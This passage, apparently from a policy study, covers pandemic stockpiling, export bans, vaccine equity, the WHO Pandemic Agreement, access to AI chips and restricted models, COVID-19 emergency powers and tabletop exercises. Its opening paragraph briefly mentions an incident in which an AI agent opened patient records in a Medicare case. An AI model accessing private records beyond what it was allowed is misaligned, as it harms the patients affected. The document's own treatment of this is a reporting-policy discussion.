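Confidentiality lowers R, and California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. Confidentiality is sensible for a near miss or an unfixed security flaw, but it is harder to defend when the incident has affected somebody outside the company. A patient whose records an agent has opened needs to know, as does the agency that has to close the security gap. A confidential system should still require the developer to tell the affected party directly, within a set time of discovery. In the Medicare case, that duty would have applied from August, whether or not the incident met California's definition.

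## Stockpiling and export bans, from influenza to COVID-19

Buying medical supplies is one of the first things governments do when they hear of an outbreak. They bought antiviral drugs in 2005, influenza vaccine in 2009, and masks and vaccines during COVID-19. Each time there was too little for every country, and those with money or factories mostly supplied themselves first.

### The rush for antivirals

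The H5N1 bird flu virus spread through Asian poultry from late 2003. It seldom passes from person to person, but about half of people with confirmed infections died, and scientists feared that it would adapt to spread more easily. Thomas Abraham, in *The Chronicle of a Disease Foretold*, describes how influenza, long a "dull but worthy" subject, became a matter of global health security from 2004 onward. In November 2005, President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. Developing countries also came under pressure to spend on influenza, although many had more urgent diseases to deal with.

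Many governments ordered oseltamivir, an antiviral drug that the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu. The United Kingdom alone spent £424 million on it between 2006 and 2013. Governments bought the drug mainly out of fear, before independent researchers had seen the full trial data. When the Cochrane network, which reviews medical evidence, examined the data in 2014, it found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and it found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital. Other researchers have found lower death rates among hospital patients who received it early, so the stockpiles may have had some benefit.

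In *Haggling over viruses*, Stefan Elbe argues that governments were trying to stockpile antivirals and vaccine when the world could not make nearly enough of either. Some developing countries realized they would probably miss out, and began to question whether they should keep handing over the virus samples that vaccine makers needed.

### Indonesia withholds its samples

For about half a century, national laboratories had sent influenza samples to a network run by WHO, though no treaty required anyone to take part. The network's specialist laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers free of charge.

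Indonesia, one of the countries hit hardest by H5N1, stopped sending virus samples to WHO in late 2006. The decision reportedly followed news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO (Fidler 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia objected that poor countries supplied the viruses used to make vaccines they could not afford.

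Indonesia argued that the samples were legally its sovereign property. Fidler considers this plausible, since no treaty governed the network and the version of the International Health Regulations then in force did not cover influenza. He is less persuaded by Indonesia's use of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty that gives countries control over their plants, animals and microbes. That treaty was meant to reward countries for looking after natural resources, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and the government wanted to get rid of it.

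The revised Regulations were due to take effect in June 2007, and governments disagreed about whether they required states to share virus samples. The Regulations oblige states to give WHO "public health information" about dangerous events. The American delegation argued that this covered samples, which states had to share without preconditions. The opposing view was that "information" means facts, not samples. Fidler sets out both readings and criticizes Indonesia's claim to own the virus, but his criticism does not address its complaint about vaccine, because a country with many human cases has a good claim to vaccine whoever owns the virus.

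Withholding samples endangered Indonesians as well as foreigners by making it harder to tell whether the virus was adapting to people. It also partly worked. In May 2007, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, asked the Director-General to set up an international vaccine stockpile and draft new terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, although *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* records that the underlying dispute remained unresolved.

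A country can use samples as a bargaining tool only while it is the main source of the virus. In 2016, Brazilian laws on access to biological material delayed the sharing of Zika samples. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* explains that negotiations became pointless when Zika reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect the virus themselves.

### Vaccine contracts in 2009

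The 2009 swine flu pandemic confirmed Indonesia's fears. Rich countries had reserved most of the world's vaccine production capacity, partly through contracts that took effect when WHO announced the pandemic. In September 2009, the United States and eight other countries promised to donate about a tenth of their vaccine. Production then ran late, and the American health secretary said Americans at high risk would get the vaccine first. Australia made sure that its domestic manufacturer, CSL, met Australian needs before exporting doses to the United States.

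WHO eventually distributed about 78 million doses to 77 countries, many of them after the worst of the 2009 influenza pandemic was over. France had ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. Because the pandemic was mild, the unequal supply probably caused far fewer deaths than it might have. Governments acted in much the same way during COVID-19, a worse pandemic.

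### Masks, then vaccines

Masks were the first supplies to run short during COVID-19. In early March 2020, Germany banned exports of protective equipment and France requisitioned masks, while Italy was asking other European countries for help. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with pandemic-related export restrictions, mainly on masks, medicines and ventilators.

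Countries began competing for vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. Anthony So and Joshua Woo counted advance orders for 7.48 billion doses in a December 2020 BMJ paper. High-income countries had 14 percent of the world's people and 51 percent of the orders. That comes to about three and a half doses per person in high-income countries and about half a dose elsewhere. Most vaccines required two doses.

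COVAX, which WHO co-led with the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, was supposed to prevent this. Countries would buy vaccine together, with donors paying for the poorest, and every participant would receive enough for the most vulnerable 20 percent of its population. But many rich countries had already made their own deals, and COVAX raised its money too late to secure early deliveries.

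| By | COVAX planned to deliver | COVAX delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2021 | About 100 million doses | About 38 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | About 900 million |
| End of 2023, when it closed | | Nearly 2 billion |

COVAX came close to its original dose target, but two years late. The vaccination gap between rich and poor countries mattered most in April 2021, when almost one in four people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in 500 in low-income countries. By the end of that year, about 75 percent of people in wealthy countries had received two doses, while in some of the poorest countries fewer than 2 percent had received any.

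Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London modeled 185 countries and estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14.4 and 19.8 million deaths in their first year. The higher figure includes estimates for deaths that official counts missed. They also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had reached WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021. This calculation adds doses where coverage fell short without taking them from other countries, so it doesn't show how many deaths sharing the existing supply would have prevented.

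Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick came closer to modeling sharing. They redistributed the vaccine available in 2021 across countries and found that fairer sharing would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths. The figure rose to 3.8 million if rich countries had also kept restrictions such as distancing for longer to make up for having fewer doses. Both models depend on clinics delivering the extra doses and people accepting them. Many poor countries struggled to deliver doses once they arrived, so the true figures may be lower, though still very large.

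### Why governments grab what they can

Nobody can quickly increase the supply of a new vaccine, because a factory needs trained staff, regulatory approval and ingredients from many countries. Paying higher prices could not have doubled production in January 2021, so for several months each dose that went to one country left one fewer for others.

A shortage also gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose two governments each need 100 doses this quarter, but the manufacturer has only 100 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 100, each gets 50. If one orders 300, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. If the other then orders 300 too, both are back to 50, and total orders are six times supply. Governments had a better reason for large orders in 2020, since they did not know which vaccines would work and it was sensible to order from several companies. But these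 orders still pushed other buyers further down the queue.

Export bans spread for a similar reason. A government that allows mask exports while its neighbors ban them may lose its own supply and be unable to buy more, so each ban makes the next one look more prudent. Bans can also reduce total supply, because manufacturers depend on foreign parts. In the spring of 2021, the Serum Institute of India, the main supplier to COVAX, complained that American controls were holding up filters and other materials it needed.

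Finally, ministers answer to voters at home. If a nurse dies after her hospital ran out of masks, a minister who allowed a factory to ship masks abroad will have to explain that decision. Foreign patients have no vote, and their deaths seldom end ministers' careers. This account does not require an enemy or a state of emergency.

### Did security language cause the hoarding?

Elbe's evidence on bird flu is the best support for the view that security language led governments to stockpile. In 2005, H5N1 was not spreading among people, yet governments rushed to stockpile because officials and scientists had described a possible pandemic as a security threat. The language also made unequal access to vaccine harder to tolerate, but that inequality already existed. People who worked on influenza already knew that poor countries lacked vaccine, and Indonesia's grievance over patents did not depend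 on security language.

COVID-19 offers better comparisons. In March 2020, French president Emmanuel Macron told his country that it was at war. A few weeks later, German president Frank-Walter Steinmeier told Germans that the pandemic was not a war. Both governments had kept masks from leaving the country in the same week in early March. This is an imperfect test, because Steinmeier's office is largely ceremonial and he spoke after the ban, but the difference in language had no visible effect on the policy.

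India is a stronger case because the same government changed its behavior. Until the spring of 2021, it exported about 66 million doses of vaccine under Vaccine Maitri, or "vaccine friendship". When a huge wave of infections reached India, the government halted most exports and did not resume supplies to COVAX until November. Indians were dying in large numbers, and people wanted to know why the doses had gone abroad. The government had not started describing vaccines as a security matter before it halted exports.

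Governments behave this way with other goods too. During the food price crisis of 2007–08, India, Vietnam and many other countries restricted exports of rice and other staples. Prices rose further, which led to more bans. Anyone who blames global health security for vaccine hoarding has to explain why governments hoarded rice in much the same way. Even Think Global Health, in its essay against the concept of health security, observes that countries in every region turned to nationalistic policies.

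Trade ties and contracts can deter governments from banning vaccine exports. By October 2021, factories in the European Union had exported over a billion doses, about half of what they made. The EU had required export permits since January 2021, but its governments had refused only one shipment, of 250,000 doses to Australia. European factories needed foreign ingredients, and companies had signed contracts with buyers abroad, so a general ban would have risked retaliation and lawsuits. China also exported vaccine on a large scale, but it had few cases at home, so it faced less pressure to stop.

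In the summer of 2021, millions of Johnson & Johnson vaccine doses bottled in South Africa went to Europe, where far more people had already been vaccinated. South Africa had little choice, because its own purchase contract with the company had required it to waive the right to restrict exports, The New York Times reported. South Africans were at least as frightened as Europeans, so whether a government hoards depends on its bargaining power as well as its fear.

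Security institutions affected how much of its vaccine a country could keep. The American government used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to put its own orders ahead of everyone else's, and the Defense Department helped run the vaccine program. American factories exported almost no vaccine until the spring of 2021. The United Kingdom got a similar result from a well-written contract with AstraZeneca, so a wartime law was useful but not essential. On this evidence, any government under enough pressure will try to hoard, and security policy mainly gives it better tools and an earlier start.

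### The influenza framework of 2011

If governments hoard under pressure, they have to agree on sharing beforehand. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, after the dispute with Indonesia. Under the framework, countries share influenza samples through WHO's network, and companies that use the network pay for preparedness in poorer countries. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* gives the current total as $28 million a year. Companies also sign contracts promising WHO part of their products in a future pandemic.

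WHO has secured about 11 percent of future pandemic influenza vaccine production under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) reports 19 contracts with manufacturers, covering more than 900 million vaccine doses as well as antivirals, tests and syringes. These contracts are binding on the companies, although the framework is not binding on states.

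There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, so its terms for sharing vaccine did not apply to COVID-19 in 2020.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Governments tried to fill that gap with the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Burci and colleagues describe how, during the negotiations, rich countries prioritized "security", meaning measures that reduce the risk of future pandemics, while developing countries prioritized "equity". The final text includes some of each.

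The treaty's main promise on vaccines is in Article 12, under which each participating manufacturer must offer WHO a target of 20 percent of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it makes them in a pandemic emergency ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). At least half of that share must be donated, and WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices. WHO would then distribute the products by risk and need. A fixed share of production was one of the developing countries' main demands, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025).

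Companies made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, so 20 percent would have been about 2.2 billion, slightly more than COVAX's target. The bigger improvement would be in timing, because WHO would get a fifth of each month's output from the beginning, while COVAX had to wait behind earlier buyers.

Contracts bind manufacturers but not the governments that control exports. The Serum Institute had a contract with COVAX, and India stopped the doses anyway. Article 14 is much softer on this point. Governments "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, and they "should avoid" national stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed their needs. Each government would judge its own needs while frightened. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations do not help much, because they make WHO responsible for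 improving access and ask states only to support it as their laws and resources allow.

Even the 20 percent share is not yet in force. Governments left the details to an annex on *pathogen access and benefit sharing*, which would set out how countries share samples and genetic sequences and what they get in return. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished. The World Health Assembly was supposed to approve the annex in May 2026 but extended the talks by up to a year. The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) quotes South Africa's delegate warning that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex".

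*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two designs now competing. Under the African countries' "federated model", samples and raw data stay with the country or region that collected them, and companies must accept binding terms before they get access. The European Union's "hybrid model" would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and give different users different kinds of access. Both include contracts and a way of tracing each sample, so the main disagreement is over who controls access and when a user's obligations begin.

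European governments argue that imposing obligations from the first stage of research would slow that research and drive companies to get pathogens elsewhere. IFPMA, the drug industry's international association, says one manufacturer lost 40 percent of its vaccine production capacity in 2021 because it was legally unclear whether it could use the best strain. IFPMA does not name the company or the country, so the claim is hard to check. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November 2026, replied that being able to find a pathogen somewhere is different from having lawful and traceable access to it, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Indonesia, nearly twenty years after its own dispute, said that "no country wants its response to the next pandemics to depend on charity".

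A UN General Assembly meeting of leaders on September 25, 2026, was meant to advance the talks. In the July draft of the declaration, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), leaders expressed deep concern about unequal access to health products during COVID-19 and looked forward to a timely end to the annex negotiations. The United States and a few other countries blocked consensus. The Assembly adopted the declaration on October 12 by a vote of 153 to three, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026). The declaration is not binding, and campaigners complained that it contains few measurable commitments.

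Two weeks of talks in Geneva ended on November 13 with "significant progress" but no annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds of talks between January and March, before the Assembly meets in May 2027. After that, 60 countries have to ratify the agreement. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired the independent review of the COVID-19 response, said in May 2026 that ratification could take two to three years. If another pandemic starts before then, governments will have little to rely on beyond the influenza framework and their own contracts.

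### Chips, computing reserves and restricted models

Advanced AI needs specialized chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Chip factories, like vaccine factories, take years to build, so in the meantime a chip that goes to one buyer is unavailable to another. Access is already very uneven. In 2025, Oxford researchers found that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI.

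The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to limit Chinese military power. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, countries such as China and Russia could buy almost nothing, and the rest, including Poland and Switzerland, faced limits. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before most of it took effect.

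Security policy caused the rationing under these controls, which reverses the pattern in health. Germany banned mask exports because Germans needed the masks. The United States limited Poland's chip purchases to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the most advanced AI in friendly hands, not because Americans had run out of chips. Later in 2025, the US Senate passed a measure closer to vaccine hoarding, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China and certain other countries. Congress dropped it from the final law.

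Some governments are also building public computing capacity, as the United Kingdom has done for its researchers and India for its start-ups. Unlike Tamiflu, chips are not worth stockpiling because they soon become outdated. A government would instead use its computers every day and decide in an emergency whose work to interrupt. If it wanted to help other countries, it could promise them a share of computing time in advance, as manufacturers promise WHO a share of vaccine.

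An AI model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Some developers therefore restrict such models to selected organizations at first, so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. These organizations tend to be large and close to the developer. A hospital in Jakarta probably has older software and fewer engineers than an American bank, and it may have to wait longer for help.

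Vaccine makers could not give everyone a dose in early 2021, but an AI developer could give everyone a copy of its model almost at once. Developers restrict a model because some users would do harm with it, so the demand for equal access is weaker than it is for vaccines. A restricted model is more like a dangerous virus sample, which a responsible laboratory shares only with others that can handle it safely. However, the model's benefits can spread in a way that vaccine doses cannot. If a company with access finds and repairs a flaw in a widely used program, every user can install the repair, including a hospital in Jakarta. The exceptions are systems that nobody else uses or that nobody maintains.

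COVID-19 showed that being able to copy a virus's genetic sequence does not guarantee access to a vaccine. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new virus, and the American company Moderna used it to design a vaccine within days, without a sample. People in poor countries could download the same sequence, but they lacked vaccine factories and doses. Similarly, anyone can copy an AI model that its developer publishes, but the largest models need a great many chips to run. A country without those chips has to rent computing power from companies abroad, whose governments could cut it off.

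Countries without an AI industry also have less to bargain with than Indonesia had in 2006. They can offer reports of cyberattacks on their hospitals and power companies, but attackers usually strike in many countries, so a developer can learn about their methods elsewhere. These countries would depend more on advance promises from developers and their governments. A developer could contract to run its restricted model for foreign hospitals and utilities and report the flaws it found, without handing over the model. India's vaccine exports suggest that the developer's own government would also have to sign, because it could order the service to stop.

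## Domestic emergency powers during COVID-19

Export bans limited what foreigners could buy, but most government orders in 2020 told residents to stay at home, keep away from relatives and close their businesses. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, called these restrictions the "biggest rollback of individual freedoms ever undertaken by governments during peacetime", as quoted in *Democratic backsliding and resilience in extraordinary times*. Many were reasonable, since the virus was killing large numbers of people and nobody had a proven vaccine until late in the year. It is harder to say which governments went further than the disease required, and whether talk of security led them to do so.

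### Decrees, curfews and phones

In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. Ghana passed a law so vague that its president could use it for purposes unrelated to the pandemic. Zambia's parliament stopped meeting from July until mid-September, although legislators had met remotely in New Zealand and outdoors in Uganda. Australia closed its borders to most foreigners and, until November 2021, stopped most of its own citizens from leaving.

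*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle et al., 2021) describes some of the worst enforcement. Kenyan police killed at least 21 people while enforcing curfews between March and July 2020, according to Amnesty International. In the Philippines, officials confined rule-breakers in dog cages and coffins. El Salvador detained hundreds of people accused of breaking restrictions, in some cases before it had announced those restrictions.

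Several governments used phones to trace infections. Israel let its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, search location data with a system built for counterterrorism. Singapore's tracing app recorded which phones had been near each other.

Limits on gatherings also applied to protests. In March 2021, London police broke up a vigil for Sarah Everard, whom a serving police officer had murdered, and a court later ruled that the police had violated the organizers' rights. Belarus detained a journalist for questioning the official COVID-19 statistics. Zimbabwe made false reporting about the virus a crime and then used the law against critics of the government.

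### What counts as a violation

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 173 states have ratified, allows a government to *derogate* from certain rights in an emergency, meaning that it suspends its obligation to respect them. The government must declare the emergency, notify the UN Secretary-General, do only what the situation strictly requires, and avoid discrimination. It may never suspend the ban on torture or the freedom of thought and religion.

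The Siracusa Principles, guidelines that scholars wrote in 1984, apply similar tests to health measures. Forman, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2025) write in *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* that under these principles a restriction must respond to a pressing need, be proportionate, have a basis in law, and be the least restrictive option available. Forman and colleagues criticize the 2024 amendments to the Regulations for adding nothing on lockdowns or vaccine certificates.

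Edgell and colleagues turned these standards into data for the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which measures democracy around the world. Research assistants answered 15 questions about each of 144 countries for three periods between March and December 2020. The researchers combined the answers into scores for seven kinds of violation, then added these scores and divided by the maximum possible total, giving an index from 0 (no violations) to 1 (the worst possible record). They counted lockdowns and school closures only if these were indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced, and they did not count postponed elections.

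| Violation | Countries, March to December 2020 |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breaches of rights that states may never suspend | 11 |
| Widespread abuse by police or soldiers | 6 |

Only 14 countries had no violations. Police or soldiers committed widespread abuse in six countries, some of them democracies: Argentina, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda and Venezuela. Disinformation included President Trump's promotion of the drug hydroxychloroquine and the Tanzanian president's denial that there was a problem.

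The figure for the media is less reliable than the others as a measure of what the pandemic changed. The assistants could not separate new censorship from old, so they scored the general state of press freedom. A government that had jailed journalists for years could therefore score up to 0.15 on the index before it responded to COVID-19. Scores on other questions are probably too low, because Edgell and colleagues told assistants who were unsure to record the milder answer, as they explain in *Pandemic Backsliding*, the project's online dashboard.

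### Violations and death rates

Leaders who broke these standards usually claimed to be saving lives. Edgell and colleagues tested this claim by comparing each country's score with its reported COVID-19 deaths per million people in the same period. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.52) after adjusting for deaths in the previous period, the age and health of the population, health spending and the level of democracy before the pandemic.

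The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of violations. For two countries 0.2 apart on the index, it is consistent with the worse offender having anywhere from about a quarter fewer reported deaths to about a sixth more. The relationship also changed direction, as violations were associated with more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 and fewer in the fourth. Still, governments that suspend rights ought to be able to show a benefit, and these data do not show one. The result is not an argument against lockdowns, which the index mostly leaves out.

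Two kinds of violation were more consistently linked to deaths. Countries where police or soldiers abused people reported more deaths, perhaps because violence made people less willing to follow the rules, or because governments turned to violence where people were already ignoring them. Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths. Edgell and colleagues suspect that these governments were hiding deaths, which seems likely. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* finds that more democratic countries reported more deaths, with a correlation of 0.38. It also finds that seventeen countries apparently reported no deaths by December 2020, though most were small and some may have had no data.

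A better measure is excess mortality, the number of deaths above the average of earlier years, because it does not depend on how officials record the cause of death. This measure gave the same overall result, but the researchers had figures for only 63 countries, none in sub-Saharan Africa.

### The case for calling it securitization

The response to COVID-19 looks at first like a textbook case of securitization, because leaders said that a virus threatened the nation, the public accepted this, and governments set ordinary rules aside. *Applying Securitization's Second Generation to COVID-19*, an article from E-International Relations, argues that Britain and Serbia both securitized the disease explicitly. In *The right to breathe*, a series of interviews for the Transnational Institute, a campaigning research group, Kundnani compares the response to the "war on terror", with its closed borders,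 wider police powers and suspicion of people whom officials considered dangerous.

Israel's phone-tracking system for COVID-19 came from counterterrorism, and critics feared that such surveillance would outlast the disease. Israel's Supreme Court restricted the tracking, which was run by the Shin Bet security agency, in March 2021. Singapore's government had said it would use data from its app only to trace infections, but in January 2021 it admitted that the police could use the data in criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes. In 2023, the government closed the program and said it had deleted the data, apart from records used in one murder case. Officials in both countries found surveillance powers useful beyond their first purpose, but the pandemic programs themselves did not become permanent.

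### Three objections

Duarte and Valença (2021) object that securitization theory focuses on dramatic declarations and so misses control through routine and bureaucracy. Much of the pandemic response took this form, through paperwork, apps, certificates and health ministry orders that nobody announced in a speech. This is a good criticism of the Copenhagen School, but less so of scholars such as Bigo, who had already studied security as administrative routine. Many governments did make dramatic declarations, however, and those still need explaining.

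Holland and Jarvis (2024), in *COVID-19 and the Limits of Critical Security Theory*, think the theory has the order of events wrong, because the audience can want or take precautions before its leaders call for them. In Britain in the spring of 2020, more than half the population wanted stricter measures than the government had introduced, and people bought masks while officials were still saying that healthy people did not need them.

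Holland and Jarvis also discuss the "COVID-secure" workplaces that the British government created when it ended the first lockdown. Employers put up screens and floor tape, judged for themselves whether they had done enough, and displayed a certificate. Securitization theory treats danger as an interruption of normal life, but here the danger was everywhere and officials declared certain rooms safe. They were often wrong, because the virus spread mostly through the air and small screens did little to stop it.

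The reversed order is less damaging to securitization theory than it seems. Someone other than ministers had persuaded the British public, and scientists and news reports from Italian hospitals are obvious candidates. The point about workplaces is more serious because it bears on Wæver's preference for "less security, more politics". Treating COVID-19 less as an emergency meant sending employees into shared rooms, and people in poorly paid jobs had little choice about going. Holland and Jarvis conclude that the preference for desecuritization suits people who were already fairly safe. They studied one country, but people anywhere who cannot count on protection in ordinary times have good reason to want emergency measures.

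Kirk and McDonald start from the emergency measures and ask whether these depended on talk of war. They compared how leaders in Britain, Australia and New Zealand justified national lockdowns or border closures in March 2020, and found that the leaders justified similar extreme measures very differently. Stephane Baele's comparison of British and American speeches also suggests that language was a poor guide to policy. The British speeches centered on saving lives and the American ones on war. Yet Britain imposed a national lockdown, while President Trump, who described himself as a wartime president, left such orders to the states, which had most of the legal authority to give them.

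Kirk and McDonald found that three governments under the same pressure took similar steps whatever language they used. This counts against the simple form of the hypothesis that security framing causes emergency politics. The evidence is limited, because all three countries were rich and had similar political systems, and all three governments were warning of a serious danger to life. It shows that leaders did not need one particular vocabulary, but not that they could have closed a country without describing any threat.

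### Emergency law in Lesotho, health law in Malawi

If the legal label matters, a government that declares a state of emergency would be more likely to abuse its powers than one that relies on an ordinary health statute. Lesotho and Malawi, two southern African countries with competitive elections, allow a rough test. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021), a V-Dem policy brief that extends the same data to June 2021, covers both.

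In March 2020, Lesotho's prime minister, Thomas Thabane, declared a state of emergency and shut down parliament. The High Court ruled in April that shutting down parliament was illegal. Parliament resumed, the government issued later measures within narrower legal limits, and Lesotho's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1.

Malawi's president, Peter Mutharika, declared a state of disaster but based his planned lockdown on the Public Health Act. The courts found the lockdown unconstitutional because it bypassed the legislature, and ordered lawmakers to write a new law. Malawi scored 0.10 in every period except early 2021, when police beat a journalist who had asked to photograph them enforcing the rules.

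The country that used emergency law scored worse at first, mainly because Thabane closed parliament, which the emergency did not require. Both leaders tried to act without their legislatures, judges stopped both, and the two countries ended with the same score. The courts therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of law. Kolvani and colleagues did not record how the two leaders described the virus, so their comparison cannot show whether framing mattered. The comparison of Britain, Australia and New Zealand is better evidence on that question, and differences in framing there had little visible effect on the measures.

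Ordinary health law can lack some of the checks that apply to emergency powers. Malawi's one persistent violation was that many of its health ministry's measures had no end date. Britain based its lockdowns mainly on a 1984 public health act, which let ministers avoid some of the checks in its emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act. Under that law, the regulations would have needed Parliament's approval within seven days and lapsed after 30.

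Formal declarations may even restrain governments. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that derogating helped limit abuse in states where democracy was not already declining, but did not reliably do so where it was. Governments that notify the UN may be more law-abiding in the first place, which could explain part of the effect.

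El Salvador's courts ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary detentions. He defied the rulings, and in May 2021 he organized the removal of the judges who had issued them.

### What lapsed and what lasted

Violations became less common during the first fifteen months of the pandemic. The average score fell from 0.24 in the spring of 2020 to 0.18 in the spring of 2021. The number of countries with no violations doubled from 17 to 34, and the number with major ones fell from 37 to 19. Scores fell most in low-income countries, but hardly at all in Asia and the Pacific or in the Middle East and North Africa. Censorship that began before 2020 may partly explain why scores in those regions changed so little.

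The brief also gives each country's worst score over the whole period, and its figures work out as follows:

| Worst score, March 2020 to June 2021 | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 12 | 1 |
| Minor (0.05–0.15) | 22 | 8 |
| Moderate (0.20–0.30) | 21 | 36 |
| Major (0.35 or more) | 14 | 30 |

Major violations occurred in 40 percent of autocracies and 20 percent of democracies. Still, half of the democracies, including the United States, Belgium and Costa Rica, had at least a moderate violation at some point. The index does not count proportionate lockdowns as violations, so countries such as New Zealand scored zero even though they had given their governments unusual powers.

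In many democracies, judges and legislators later reduced governments' emergency powers. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that courts sometimes went too far, forcing governments to withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus. It adds that the steepest falls in one international democracy index for 2021, in Afghanistan, Myanmar and Tunisia, had causes other than COVID-19.

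The V-Dem data end in June 2021, when many countries still had emergency measures with no time limit. The data show that violations eased, but not whether governments eventually gave up the powers. Some did, including Britain, where most of the temporary provisions in the Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, and France, which ended its state of health emergency that summer.

Hungary ended its pandemic emergency at about the same time, a few days after the government declared a new one over the war in neighboring Ukraine. Orbán went on ruling by decree.

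## Pandemic tabletop exercises, from Dark Winter to Event 201

For about twenty years before COVID-19, governments and research institutes rehearsed epidemics and the emergency powers that go with them. They mostly used tabletop exercises, discussions in which officials or experts play through an imagined crisis.

### How designers build an exercise

Designers start with a scenario, such as a new influenza virus, and choose its assumptions, including how fast the disease spreads, how many patients die and how much vaccine exists. They give each player a role, often close to a job the player has held. During play, controllers hand out briefings, memos and invented news reports on a timetable, and at set points the players have to make a decision before the story moves on. Afterwards everyone discusses what went wrong, and the organizers publish the lessons.

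Players can change some details of the story, but the designers choose most of the problems in advance. An exercise can therefore show how officials react to a vaccine shortage, but it is poor evidence that a shortage would occur.

### Dark Winter

Dark Winter took place on June 22–23, 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the principal designers were Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University, and Randall Larsen and Mark DeMier of the research company ANSER. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, initiated the exercise, and an Oklahoma City institute for preventing terrorism paid for it. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, former CIA director James Woolsey played the CIA director, and Oklahoma governor Frank Keating played himself.

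The players formed the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. They began with a meeting about Iraqi troops near Kuwait and learned that doctors had found smallpox in Oklahoma City. Health workers had eradicated the disease in the 1970s, so the players assumed an attack. Smallpox kills about 30 percent of patients, and most Americans were no longer immune. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), the full script, sets out three meetings:

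| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | Vaccine doses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 9 | 20 confirmed | None reported | 12 million |
| December 15 | 2,000 in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million |
| December 22 | 16,000 in 25 states | 1,000 | None |

By the second meeting, crowds were rioting at vaccination sites and Texas had closed its border with Oklahoma. A memo to the attorney general listed arrest without due process and military trials among the options under martial law. Other briefing slides recommended compulsory isolation of patients and penalties for spreading "dangerous information". The designers had put a disease and exceptional measures to control it on the National Security Council's agenda. They also included the harms of such measures, in reports of illegal detentions that fell most heavily on poor people and people of color.

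The exercise ended without a resolution. Anonymous letters threatened further attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf.

### Ten infections per patient

At the last meeting, the players saw a projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February. The designers labeled these worst-case numbers, which assumed no new vaccine and no effective containment, "highly speculative". CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) gives the two main assumptions, that the attackers infected 3,000 people in three shopping malls and that each patient infected 10 others.

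If each patient infects R others, the number of new cases in generation n is 3,000 × Rⁿ⁻¹. Changing only R gives these results:

| Infections per patient (R) | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
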